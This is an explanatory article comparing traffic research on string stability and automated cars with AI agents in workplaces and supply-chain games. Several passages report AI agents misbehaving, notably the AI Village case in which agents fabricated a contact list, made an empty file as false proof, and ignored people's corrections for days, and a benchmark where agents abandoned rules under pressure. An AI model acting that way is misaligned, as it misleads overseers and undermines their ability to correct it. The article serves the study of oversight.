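# Oversight and Coordination Failures in Mixed Human and AI Agent Organisations

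## Mixed autonomy on roads and in workplaces

Mixed autonomy is a setting in which people and automated agents act alongside and respond to one another. The term comes from research on roads shared by human drivers and automated vehicles, in which a machine controls the speed and sometimes the steering. *Flow* (2017), an early paper on simulating such traffic, defined mixed autonomy as everything between a system with no automation and a fully automated one, whatever the share of automated vehicles. Companies have since begun to put AI agents into the same workflows as their employees. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, in software or in the world, rather than only answering questions. Offices differ from roads in most respects, but in both places people now have to predict and correct machines that are reacting to them, and traffic researchers have been studying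 how that goes wrong for much longer.

In November 2022 researchers put 100 automated vehicles into ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 in Nashville, Tennessee, to see whether they could smooth out stop-and-go waves. Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, called it the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway. Two quantities describe such traffic. The penetration rate is the share of participants, here vehicles, that are automated. The time headway is the time between one vehicle and the next reaching the same point; at 30 metres a second, a two-second headway puts a car about 60 metres behind the one ahead.

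An office example comes from *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), which reproduces the activity log of a company's email agent. The agent had a language model write a message about an event, then sent an approval request to the employee who had started the job and waited. Instead of approving the message, the employee asked for the event date to be changed to October 31, and the agent redrafted the email. If a second agent sent the approved message and rebooked the room, the workflow would have two handoffs. A handoff is the passing of a task, or of control, from one person or agent to another. The approval request is an escalation, which is a request that a person decide before work continues. Settings in the log determine whom the agent asks, what it asks for, when, and through which channel. Together these settings form a coordination protocol,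 meaning a rule, signal or procedure that settles who acts, when, and on what information, as indicators and give-way rules do on a road.

Both scenes are cases of partial automation, the stage at which automation covers only some tasks or participants. Traffic papers also use the term for a single car. *Modeling Cascading Driver Interventions in Partially Automated Traffic* (2025) uses it for a car whose driver and cruise control share the driving. In that paper, the mix of human and automated control within each car interacts with the mix across the road, because a disturbance that grows along a line of cars can lead drivers further back to switch the system off and take over by hand.

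### Levels and kinds of automated driving

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Level 1 the machine controls either speed or steering, and at Level 2 it controls both, but the person must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car does not need a person to take over as long as it stays within the area and conditions its maker designed it for. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere without needing a person to take over.

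The levels grade how much of the driving the person still does. They do not cover how a car responds to the vehicles around it, which is often what matters for traffic. Researchers also tend to group together three kinds of automated car that respond to surrounding vehicles quite differently.

Adaptive cruise control is a common driver aid that adjusts a car's speed to keep a set gap to the car ahead. On its own it is Level 1. Manufacturers sell it for comfort and safety, not for its effect on the traffic behind. Wave-smoothing controllers are research systems that also set a car's speed, but they are designed to smooth the traffic behind it. Piccoli calls the Nashville cars autonomous vehicles, though people sat at the wheel and steered. Driverless taxis are Level 4, carry paying passengers through city streets, and have to deal with pedestrians, double-parked vans and four-way stops. They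 are still rare. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, Waymo provides about 500,000 paid trips a week, roughly 0.01 per cent of American car trips. A result about cruise control on a motorway is therefore weak evidence about how pedestrians treat a robotaxi, even when papers on both have "autonomous vehicles" in the title.

With that caution, traffic research offers three findings:

- A small slowdown can grow as it passes back along a line of cars, until vehicles far behind the original cause come to a stop.
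- Drivers and automated vehicles can misjudge each other's next move, because each acts on conventions that the other does not share.
- Some people, once they have learned that an automated vehicle will give way, take priority from it that they would not take from a human driver.

A line of followers has string stability if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one to the next, so a slowdown that grows along the line is a case of string instability. Exploitation means gaining at an automated agent's expense by relying on its predictable caution or compliance, for example by taking priority from an automated car because it is sure to yield.

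### How agents join an organisation

In the simplest arrangement, one employee has one assistant. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in mid-2026 about their use of agents for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an Australian government-funded report. The agents they found inside the companies were mostly coding assistants, research agents and personal assistants, in jobs where an employee or a software test can check the result. Agents that work for different employees still interact through shared documents, calendars and code, usually without anyone having planned it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on such side effects, describes scheduling agents that committed to a plan before anyone had checked whether everyone involved was free.

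An agent can also join a whole team. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Tag, an agent that works in a team's channel on the messaging service Slack. Anthropic's product head Cat Wu told Fortune (2026) that the company's earlier tools were "very single-player". Anyone in the channel can give Claude Tag work, see what it is doing and redirect it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), one setting also lets the agent act unprompted, for instance by following up on a task that has gone quiet. Anthropic says an internal version produces 65% of its product team's code. The company is describing its own product and is hardly a typical firm, but the figure gives an idea of how much of a team's work such an agent can do.

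*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a large technology company placed in the chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams over five months. The researchers, who work at Google, interviewed 17 of its users. Some found it a "lifesaver", while others spent their time cleaning up after it. In one team, the agent compared versions of documents and marked every difference as an error, although the differences were only normal revisions. The developers arrived the next day to a pile of notifications, and one participant said that many of them lost part of the morning as a result.

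In a pipeline, the agent does one stage of a fixed sequence and passes the result on. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 systems in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. One team had agents prepare requests for insurance approval on behalf of clinicians. In 68% of the systems surveyed in 2025, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that customer-facing pipelines still mostly used discrete handoffs, often with only one agent active at a time, and that companies rarely connected agents across departments on purpose.

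A person's role in the pipeline is often to sign off on an agent's work. In *A-SAW* (2026), a workflow for documenting software architecture, the agent writes every draft, named architects review and sign it, and signing transfers responsibility to them. This works while there are few things to sign. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them, and recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and how reversible the action is.

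Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) counted 15 times as many active agents in its Microsoft 365 office software as a year before. An agent counts as active if someone uses it on at least one day in a 28-day period, or if it completes one run by itself. The figure shows fast growth from an unstated base, but not a penetration rate, which for an office would be something like the share of tasks that agents handle. Written protocols seem to be lagging. In Microsoft's survey of 20,000 workers who use AI, only 26% of the most advanced users and 19% of the rest reported that their team had documented, repeatable agent workflows, human handoffs and quality standards.

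### Coordination failures and oversight failures

In a coordination failure, each part works but the combination does not. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical but ordinary example. A contractor asks the company chatbot for a flight to Sydney next week, two nights, with a hotel near the conference venue. The chatbot passes an accurate summary to a booking agent. The summary has no departure airport or cabin class because the contractor mentioned neither, so the booking agent fills both gaps with what is usually right for the company's travellers, who tend to be executives leaving from head office. The contractor ends up with a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Each agent might well pass a test of its own job, but the handoff between them is at fault. Reid and colleagues propose using a form that stops the booking if the airport field is empty.

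Oversight is a person's ability to notice, judge and correct what an automated agent does, in time for it to matter. An oversight failure occurs when nobody who is able to correct an error does so in time. Suppose the company had required a manager to approve the booking, and the manager, with forty other requests waiting, approved it without looking at the airport. This would add an oversight failure to the original coordination failure. The two need different fixes. The form would prevent this error, but the manager would still be just as inattentive to others. A more careful manager would catch this ticket, but that would not stop the next request from being vague.

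People can also notice an agent's error and fail to correct it. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a fitting name, which the agents then treated as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days. People repeatedly told them that there was no such list, but they kept looking until a person stepped in to end the search. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that people need to be able to assess agents while they run, because reviewing the finished output does not reliably catch their errors.

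Oversight and coordination failures also occur on roads. Changing Lanes describes a hypothetical four-way stop where two drivers and two robotaxis arrive at the same moment. The drivers gesture and edge forward, while the robotaxis keep waiting for a level of certainty they never reach. The junction jams even though no vehicle is defective, which is a coordination failure. An oversight failure occurs when a driver looks up from a phone too late to override the cruise control.

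### How little direct research exists

It is largely unknown whether the three traffic findings hold for offices, mainly because few people have studied the question. Reid and colleagues wrote one of the most thorough reports on how groups of agents fail, but it covers only interactions between agents. They describe a workforce in which people and agents delegate work to each other as a possible trajectory, and leave its analysis to future work.

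Most of the sizeable literature on "human-AI teams" concerns groups much smaller than an organisation. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 experimental papers published up to April 2025. In 34 of them, the team was one person and one AI. Some studies had several people or several AIs, but none had several of both. The person commonly had to accept or reject a recommendation, and many of the tasks were video games or sorting images. Hughes and Habli also found no study in which the people and the AI deliberately held opposing views.

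This matters for the comparison with traffic. A disturbance cannot grow along a line that has only two members. People are unlikely to exploit a machine when they share a goal with it and gain nothing by taking advantage of it. Mismatched expectations could appear in a pair, but Qadri and colleagues note that the experiments tend to be short and often use groups of strangers, who have no settled habits for an agent to misread. The lack of reported traffic failures in these studies is therefore very weak evidence that offices are free of them.

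Without data, researchers rely on theory, and their theories differ. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, argue that long-standing principles of human management also apply to hybrid teams: delegating clearly, writing handoffs that either a colleague or a model could follow, and escalating unusual cases to a person. Much of their evidence is Anthropic's account of building one research product out of many agents, which is weak support for advice about mixed teams. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) agrees that groups of agents face the same problems of dividing and coordinating work as human organisations, but argues that they behave differently because no social ties hold their routines in place. If that is right, a rule that works in a human team may fail when half the members are agents.

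Experiments closer to the question began to appear in 2026. *CooperBench* (2026) found that January's coding agents performed much worse when they cooperated than a single agent did with the same total workload. It tested only agents working with other agents, and conjectures that the result extends to agents working with people. *CoworkerBench* (2026), from November, comes closer to office life by placing agents as coworkers in a simulated organisation. It also categorised the checks they failed. In 450 failed checks, the agent had signed off hours before its shift ended and so missed later messages and decisions. In another 271, the agent had the right rule available but gave way when a manager or colleague pushed, which looks a lot like the compliance that exploitation depends on.

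*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of simulation methods, found few that represent how drivers change their behaviour as automated vehicles become more common. Data that follow drivers and automated vehicles over time, at different penetration rates, do not yet exist at scale. Researchers therefore know more about how a line of cars responds when the leader brakes than about what people learn to do after years of sharing the road with automated vehicles. The second question is more relevant to an office with a permanent AI agent in its team chat.

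## How small disturbances grow along a line of cars or a chain of tasks

Whether a slowdown grows as it passes back along a line of cars depends on the rule each car uses to follow the one ahead. For a simple rule, the condition for string stability, meaning that the slowdown does not grow, is short enough to derive in full.

### The condition for string stability

Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, model a car on adaptive cruise control with this rule:

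acceleration = k₁(s − τv) + k₂(u − v)

The car's own speed is v, and the speed of the car ahead is u. The gap between the two cars is s, not counting the few metres the car would keep at a standstill. The target time gap is τ, so the target value of s at the car's current speed is τv. (The time gap is a little shorter than the time headway, which also includes the length of the car.) The first term corrects the gap and the second matches the leader's speed, and k₁ and k₂ set the strength of each correction.

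Suppose the leader's speed rises and falls gently once every T seconds. The angular frequency of this wave is ω = 2π/T, so slow waves have a small ω. The follower's speed settles into a wave with the same period. The gain G is the size of the follower's swing divided by the size of the leader's. The line is string stable if G is at most 1 at every ω.

The gap changes at the rate u − v. Differentiating the rule once, with a dash for each rate of change, therefore gives:

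v″ + (k₁τ + k₂)v′ + k₁v = k₂u′ + k₁u

For a wave, taking a rate of change is the same as multiplying by iω, where i is the square root of −1. Comparing the sizes of the two sides gives the gain:

G² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / [(k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁τ + k₂)²ω²]

G is at most 1 when the bottom of this fraction is at least as large as the top. Multiply out, and k₁² and k₂²ω² cancel. Dividing what remains by ω² leaves:

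ω² + k₁(k₁τ² + 2k₂τ − 2) ≥ 0

Very slow waves are the hardest to damp, because ω² then adds almost nothing. For them to pass the test as well, the bracket must not be negative, which gives the condition:

k₁τ² + 2k₂τ ≥ 2

A longer time gap helps, and so does a stronger response to the leader's speed. The standstill distance makes no difference.

Gunter and colleagues simulate two lines in which k₁ and k₂ are both 0.5. With a time gap of 3.2 seconds, the left side is 5.12 + 3.2 = 8.32, and the line is stable. With a gap of 0.75 seconds, it is 0.28 + 0.75 = 1.03, and the line is unstable. Even in the unstable line, waves shorter than about 9 seconds die out. A wave of about 13 seconds grows fastest, by some 11 per cent at each car, whereas in the stable line the same wave shrinks by almost half at each car. But the stable line needs more road. At 30 metres a second, its gap is 96 metres, compared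 with about 22 metres in the unstable line, so it carries far fewer cars.

With a gain of 1.1, each car's speed swings 10 per cent more than that of the car ahead. Over 20 cars the gains multiply to 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, so a dip of 2 metres a second at the front grows to more than 13. With a gain of 0.95 the factor is about 0.36, and the same dip shrinks to 0.7 metres a second. Li and Zhou (2025) point out in *Nonlinear Oscillatory Response of Automated Vehicle Car-following* that multiplying gains along a long enough unstable line would imply that cars drive backwards, so a realistic calculation needs limits on speed and acceleration. On a road, the growth ends when cars stop, producing a stop-and-go wave.

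### Waves made by people and by cruise control

People can produce such a wave without any automation. In an experiment that Sugiyama and colleagues published in 2008, 22 drivers circled a ring 230 metres round. According to the news report *An accident?* (2008), they were asked to hold 30 kilometres an hour. The cars started evenly spaced, at the same speed and with nothing obstructing them. Tiny fluctuations grew until a jam formed and travelled backwards round the ring at about the speed of a jam on a motorway. The experiment settled an old argument, at least for crowded roads, by showing that a jam can form without a bottleneck to trigger it.

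Adaptive cruise control can also make disturbances grow, even though it should react faster than a human driver and have no lapses of attention. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of seven cars of the 2018 model year from two manufacturers. Each car followed a lead car through set changes of speed, over more than 1,200 miles of driving in all. The researchers fitted the rule above to each car's behaviour, with an added delay for the sensors. All seven systems were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap settings.

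Putting the fitted values into the condition above, and ignoring the delay, gives totals between about 0.3 and 0.9 for the fourteen combinations of car and gap setting, well below the 2 needed for stability. Even the longest gap settings did not make the cars stable, partly because most of the systems also responded more weakly at those settings. One full-size sedan had a total of about 0.59 at its shortest gap. To reach 2 at that gap, it would have had to respond to the leader's speed about three and a half times as strongly.

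The researchers also checked the result on a real line of eight cars. The leader slowed from about 80 kilometres an hour to 71, and seven of those sedans followed on cruise control at the shortest gap. Each braked harder than the one ahead. The initial drop of about 10 kilometres an hour had grown to 40 by the last car, a gain of roughly 1.23 per car. The last car fell below its system's minimum operating speed, and the driver had to take over. The fitted model had predicted a milder slowdown in which the system stayed on, so it overstated the line's stability.

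This is good evidence about cars of one model year, but it does not show that people would have done better in the same line. Gunter and colleagues say the systems might still outperform human drivers. Not all automation behaves this way. In *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022), researchers drove a line of seven automated cars behind a leader at 20 and 30 kilometres an hour. The variation in speed was very small and grew only slightly towards the back.

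### Speed, share and clustering

Motorways will carry both human drivers and automated cars for years, and mixed traffic need not behave like the average of the two. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (November 2026), Lyu, Guo and Roncoli divided recordings of real vehicle trajectories into more than ten million four-second pieces. They fitted a standard car-following model to these pieces, separately for each pairing of human or automated leader and follower. They then used the fitted models to calculate how waves pass along lines of 100 vehicles, varying the speed, the share of cars that were automated, and how often automated cars followed one another rather than being scattered among human drivers.

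Speed had the largest effect on how much waves grew. At 10 metres a second, in the mixtures most prone to amplification, one line in twenty enlarged the worst wave by a factor of about 3.5 or more between front and back. The corresponding factor was about 1.4 at 20 metres a second and below 1.05 at 30. A factor of 3.5 requires an average gain of only about 1.3 per cent per car, which a test with two or three cars could easily miss. The waves that grew were slow, as the derivation above suggests, with periods of about a minute or longer at 10 metres a second and many minutes at higher speeds.

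Amplification was strongest when a large share of the cars were automated and those cars were bunched together. Bunching matters because a follower's behaviour depends partly on what it is following, and bunching changes how many automated cars have another automated car ahead. If each car simply multiplied the disturbance by a fixed gain, the order of the cars would not change the total. Bunching can also strengthen damping, because where automated cars damp a wave, a run of them damps it more. Whether dedicated lanes for automated cars are a good idea therefore depends on how the cars respond at the speeds used there.

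Automation also changed how many cars the road could carry. The automated cars kept longer headways than people did at 10 metres a second, so adding more of them reduced the flow, but at 20 and 30 metres a second they kept shorter headways and increased the flow. In simulations on a ring road, mixtures with many bunched automated cars reached a higher peak flow at those two higher speeds, but their flow fell more sharply once the road became too crowded.

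Lyu and colleagues use these results to explain why published findings on automation disagree so much. Studies that assume cars communicating with one another, or controllers designed to calm traffic, tend to find improvements, while studies of systems people can buy tend to find long reaction delays and instability. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their own recordings of fast automated cars come largely from motorways, so some of the apparent effect of automation may be due to the road.

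### Whether human drivers damp disturbances

In June, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* that seems to contradict the ring-road experiment. They analysed records of 25 cars that people drove in single file along a straight road in Hefei, China. In the run shown in the paper, the leader averaged about 39 kilometres an hour, small changes of speed stayed scattered, and no wave formed. A line of cars on cruise control behind the same leader produced six bands of stop-and-go traffic.

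Their explanation is that people do not keep a constant time gap. Above a speed of about 14 to 34 kilometres an hour, depending on the driver and the run, the widest gaps that drivers leave grow faster than a constant time gap would require. The researchers found the same turning point in three separate sets of human driving data. The extra room lets a driver absorb a slowdown gradually instead of passing it on. Cruise control keeps nearly the same time gap at every speed, so it lacks this extra room. This fits the condition above, in which a larger τ favours stability.

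The comparison is weaker than it looks because the human line was recorded and the cruise-control line was simulated. All 24 simulated followers had identical settings taken from one fitted system. In the calmest of the four scenarios, their typical (root-mean-square) acceleration was about 6.2 metres per second squared, twice the simulation's limit on commanded acceleration. Zhou and colleagues attribute the excess to hard braking in stop-and-go events. Real drivers would be unlikely to tolerate that, and in the eight-car test the system switched itself off after one large slowdown. The speeds also differed. The seven-car tests, which provided the form of the simulation's model, ran above 40 kilometres an hour, and four of the seven systems do not work below that speed, but the human lines in the comparison averaged between 13 and 45 kilometres an hour.

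A more serious problem is that the Hefei drivers did not generally damp disturbances. *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following* (2014), by Jiang, Hu and colleagues, first reported the experiment. Jiang is also an author of the 2026 paper. The variation in speed increased along the line, and when the leader drove at about 15 kilometres an hour, some cars near the back occasionally stopped completely. *On some experimental features of car-following behavior and how to model them* (2015), which Zhou and colleagues cite for the data, also describes stop-and-go movement at the back when the line was slow. In one run in Zhou and colleagues' own table of results, the human drivers spent 15 per cent of the time almost at a standstill.

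In all four scenarios in the table, the people varied their speed less than the modelled cruise control did behind the same leader. But the smooth run is only one of several, so "humans damp disturbances" is too strong a summary of the experiment.

It is still unclear why some lines of human drivers jam and others flow, and the experiments differ in several ways at once. *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) compares the Hefei line with a ring-road experiment in Tucson, Arizona. The Tucson researchers had one car hold a steady speed for part of each run, which in effect made it the leader of a line.

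| Experiment | Road | Length of road per car | Instruction to drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugiyama and colleagues | Ring, 230 m | About 10.5 m | Hold 30 km/h |
| Tucson | Ring, 260 m | About 12 to 14 m | Follow as in rush hour and close any gap that opens |
| Hefei | Straight, 3.2 km | Drivers' choice, often 15 to 40 m | Drive normally, without overtaking |

Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference between the Tucson and Hefei experiments in how the variation in speed grew along the line, even though the Tucson drivers, whom the researchers had told to catch up, accelerated and braked much more. When the lead car travelled at about 25 kilometres an hour, the standard deviation of speed rose from about 0.3 metres a second at the first car to 1.28 at the seventeenth in both experiments. They also ran a separate test on a circular and a straight track and judged the two equivalent.

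That equivalence holds when a steady leader breaks the circle, as in Tucson. Sugiyama's ring had no leader, so a wave that reached the last car passed to the first and came round again. No driver could drop back for long, because the ring fixed the average spacing. On the Hefei road, a wave left the line at the back, and each run lasted only a few minutes. These differences probably explain part of the conflict.

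Speed probably explains another part. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the boundary between growing and fading disturbances at about 8 to 11 metres a second (29 to 40 kilometres an hour). Sugiyama's drivers were asked to hold a speed near the bottom of that range, and the smooth run at Hefei was near the top.

In both experiments the variation grew quickly at first and then more slowly towards the back. It would have grown faster and faster if each driver had amplified the one ahead by a fixed percentage. One of the curves that Zheng and colleagues fitted rises roughly with the square root of a car's position in the line. This is what one would expect if each driver simply added a small error of their own, because independent errors partly cancel, so sixteen of them together are only four times as large as one. Jiang and colleagues saw drivers doing something like this. At a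 nearly constant 25 kilometres an hour, one driver's spacing drifted from about 15 metres to more than 30. Variation at the back of a line can therefore arise because followers magnify what they receive, or because they each add some error of their own, even behind a perfectly steady leader.

### The bullwhip effect in supply chains

Firms that order stock from one another also form a line. A shop orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a factory. Orders tend to vary more at each step away from the customer, which economists and operations researchers call the bullwhip effect. A small model shows how it can arise even if nobody panics.

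Suppose a shop's daily demand varies around a steady average, independently from day to day. The shop forecasts demand by averaging the last p days. Deliveries take L days, and each day the shop orders enough to bring its stock, including goods already on order, up to a target of L days of forecast demand plus a fixed reserve. If yesterday's demand was 10 units higher than demand on the day it replaced in the average, the forecast rises by 10/p and the target by 10L/p. The shop therefore orders an amount equal to yesterday's demand, plus L/p times the difference between yesterday's demand and demand on the day that dropped out of the average.

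Yesterday's demand thus enters the order with a weight of 1 + L/p, and the old day's demand with a weight of −L/p. Variance is the usual measure of spread, and for independent days it adds up by the squares of the weights. The variance of the orders divided by the variance of demand is then:

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With a two-day lead time and a five-day average, the ratio is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. Doubling the lead time raises it to 3.88, while keeping the two-day lead time and averaging over 20 days lowers it to 1.22. If a second firm applies the same rule to the shop's orders, the variance of its orders is 5.1 times that of customer demand, and for a third firm it is 13.5 times. If all three forecast from the customers' actual purchases, the third firm's figure falls to about 6.3, so sharing the data greatly reduces the effect but does not remove it.

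The formula assumes independent demand, a moving-average forecast, a fixed reserve and the freedom to return surplus stock, since an order can come out negative. It also has no counterpart to a driver's time gap. A longer time gap gives a car room to absorb a disturbance, whereas a longer lead time makes a firm rely on its forecast for longer.

Researchers study the human side of the problem with the beer game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides every week how much to order. They pay for unsold stock and unmet orders, they cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) summarises earlier experiments. Sterman showed that players lose track of beer they have ordered but not yet received,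 so they order it again. Other researchers traced the bullwhip effect to forecasting, batched orders, rationing and price changes. Croson and Donohue then removed all four causes from the game and the effect persisted, partly because players still ignored beer that was already on its way.

### Language-model agents in the beer game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players with AI agents built on language models and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 groups. The best set-up, which combined a small model, Qwen-3 4B, with careful prompts, shared data and limits on orders, cut average costs by as much as 80 per cent relative to the student teams. Results depended heavily on the model. Many older models, playing without shared information,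 produced a strong bullwhip effect and had costs about ten times those of the students.

Although the average cost was low, the agents' orders differed from run to run when the researchers repeated the game with the same customer demand. The differences were small at the retailer and larger towards the factory. They also grew over time, because an unusual early order left too much or too little stock. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. It resembles the Hefei experiment, where variation appeared along the line of cars even though the lead car drove steadily.

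Sampling each decision several times did not fix the problem, which suggests a weakness in how the agents decide rather than random noise in their answers. Further training on the results of the whole chain helped most. Capping each agent's orders with a budget was simpler and also worked, because an agent that ran out of stock could no longer respond with an enormous order.

In the typhoon experiment by Joo and colleagues, from November, agents overreact to a warning that a port may close. In their version of the game, the port lies between the importer and an overseas factory. On day 11 every firm is told that the port has a 50 per cent chance of closing for three days. On day 15 an update changes the chance to 70 or 30 per cent. Mean demand is four units a day, so a closure would hold up 12 units. The importer could simply respond to the 50 per cent warning by adding half of that, six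 units, to its target stock.

The agents ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a reference chain that stocked up in proportion to the expected shortage. Most did so even at the retailer and the wholesaler, which the port does not supply directly. On average, the warning raised costs in every chain of agents, though the rise was statistically significant for only two of the four models. The warning lowered costs for the best conventional ordering rule. Even when the port did close, the warning did not measurably reduce the agents' costs.

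Taken with the formula, this complicates the usual advice to share information. Data on customers' purchases let each firm stop guessing demand from its neighbour's orders. But a warning sent to all four firms gave each a reason to add its own reserve, although one reserve, at the importer, would have been enough. A shared channel can also be used for side deals that hurt customers. *MANGO Arena* (2026), a pilot with agents in a disrupted supply chain, sets rules that separate such deals from sharing information to steady orders.

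### Handoffs and rework between people and agents

Neither beer-game experiment put people and agents in the same chain, and both counted units of stock rather than documents or decisions, so applying their results to office work is inference. It is most plausible where something can grow at each handoff, such as the number of corrections, the urgency of a request or the margin in an estimate. If four people or agents in turn each add 20 per cent to an estimate for safety, two days become just over four. A wrong or missing fact does not grow in this way. The missing departure airport in the earlier booking example led to a bad ticket, but passing the request through three more agents would not have made the error larger.

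Rework can grow much as a slowdown does. Suppose a manager changes one figure in a budget, and an agent updates the documents that quote it and alerts their owners. Some owners ask for changes to other documents, which set off further alerts. If each correction leads to r further corrections on average, one change produces 1/(1 − r) corrections in total, counting the first. That is two if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. Once r reaches 1, the total has no limit until somebody intervenes. The threshold is a gain of 1, as it is for a line of cars. People will find it hard to notice they are close to it, because each correction looks reasonable to whoever makes it.

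In the study by Qadri and colleagues, the agent that flagged every ordinary revision as an error had a very high gain at one step. The damage stopped there because its alerts went to developers, who lost part of a morning but did not pass the alerts on. If the alerts had gone to other agents instructed to fix whatever was flagged, the result might have been much worse. People can also amplify disturbances, for example by marking a routine question as urgent because the last one took too long.

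Delay makes this more likely. Repeating a request that somebody is still working on is the office equivalent of forgetting beer already on order. An agent that retries after an hour without a reply, or a colleague who asks a second agent for the same analysis, creates duplicate work that will arrive when nobody needs it. A queue for human approval lengthens the wait and so encourages more repeated requests. The obvious remedy is to show every participant what is already in progress. The budget caps in the beer game suggest another, which is to limit how much new work any one agent can create in a day.

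A company could test its own workflows roughly as the Hefei researchers did, by keeping the first step steady. It would send the same request through a workflow twenty times and count the messages, corrections and hours at each handoff. If the counts vary more at later steps, the steps themselves are producing the variation. Growth in the variation that levels off would suggest separate errors at each step, which better instructions or checks there might reduce. If the growth accelerates instead, that would suggest overreaction between steps, and making each agent more accurate at its own job may not help much.

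## Protocols that steadied mixed traffic

The gains of the cars in a line multiply, so one car with a low gain can cancel out the amplification of many others. If 20 drivers each enlarge a slow wave by 2 per cent, it grows to about 1.49 times its original size. A 21st car that passes on only 60 per cent of the wave reduces it to 0.89 times its original size, and the wave fades. If the drivers each enlarge the wave by 5 per cent, it is still 1.59 times its original size after the 21st car, so one such car is not enough. The number of automated cars needed to steady a road therefore depends on how the people around them drive, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

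### One controlled car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, report the Tucson ring-road experiment mentioned earlier. They put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 metres in circumference. One was a University of Arizona research vehicle, which a person steered throughout while the machine controlled only its speed. The penetration rate was therefore just under 5 per cent.

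University employees with ordinary safety training drove the other cars. The researchers told them to follow as they would in rush hour and close any gap that opened, so any smoothing of the traffic had to come from the controlled car. These instructions probably also made waves more likely than if people had driven as they usually do. The drivers knew that the controlled car would switch between human and automatic control, and the researchers asked them not to guess which was in use.

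Each run began with the cars evenly spaced and lasted up to ten minutes. A wave appeared every time, and the researchers let it continue for at least 45 seconds before intervening. A camera in the middle of the circle tracked the cars, and a logger in each car recorded its fuel use.

In Experiment A the car followed a rule called FollowerStopper, designed to keep it at the average speed of the traffic. An observer watching the track supplied this target speed, U. If the car ahead travels at 9 metres per second for ten seconds and then at 6 for ten seconds, a follower that holds 7.5 covers the same distance in the same time. The gap between them grows by 15 metres and then shrinks by 15 metres, and the follower never has to brake.

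The rest of the rule determines when the gap is too short for the car to keep ignoring its leader. Let c be the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead, or zero if it is not closing. Three boundaries, in metres, then divide up the possible gaps:

s₁ = 4.5 + c²/3
s₂ = 5.25 + c²/2
s₃ = 6 + c²

- Above s₃ the car drives at U, whatever the leader does.
- Between s₃ and s₂ the commanded speed slides from U down to the leader's speed as the gap shrinks.
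- Between s₂ and s₁ it slides from the leader's speed down to zero.
- Below s₁ the command is to stop.

If the leader is faster than U, the rule uses U in place of the leader's speed. The terms in c² are the distances a car needs to lose its closing speed under constant braking of 1.5 metres per second squared for s₁ and 0.5 for s₃.

Suppose U is 7.5 metres a second, the car is travelling at that speed and the leader has slowed to 4.5 metres a second. The closing speed is 3 metres a second, so the boundaries lie at 7.5, 9.75 and 15 metres. With a gap of 20 metres, the car continues at 7.5 metres a second. At about 12.4 metres the command would be 6 metres a second, and at about 8.6 metres it would be 2.25. As the car slows, the closing speed falls and the boundaries move to shorter gaps. By contrast, the cruise-control rule in the previous section responds to the leader's speed at every gap,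 so it passes on much more of the leader's changes in speed.

The researchers changed U several times during the run. At 6.5 metres a second the wave weakened but persisted, and at 7.5 it almost disappeared. At 8.0 the car was faster than the traffic, so it kept catching up with the car ahead and having to slow, and a wave formed again. When the researchers returned U to 7.5, that wave was damped too. The wave reappeared when the driver took back control of the speed.

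FollowerStopper needs someone to tell it the average speed. The rule in Experiment C, a proportional-integral controller with saturation, estimates it from the car's own movement. Controllers of this kind are common in industry and correct for both the present error and the errors built up over time. "Saturation" means that other rules take over when the gap is very short or very long. The controller repeats three steps:

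1. It averages the car's own speed over the last 38 seconds, about the time of one lap, and uses the result as U.
2. It adds a catch-up speed, which is zero for gaps of up to 7 metres and rises steadily to 1 metre a second at 30 metres. With a gap of 18.5 metres, the target is U plus 0.5.
3. It blends this target with the leader's speed. At the shortest safety distance, 4 metres, the car simply matches its leader. From 2 metres beyond that, the leader's speed drops out, and each new command is halfway between the last command and the target.

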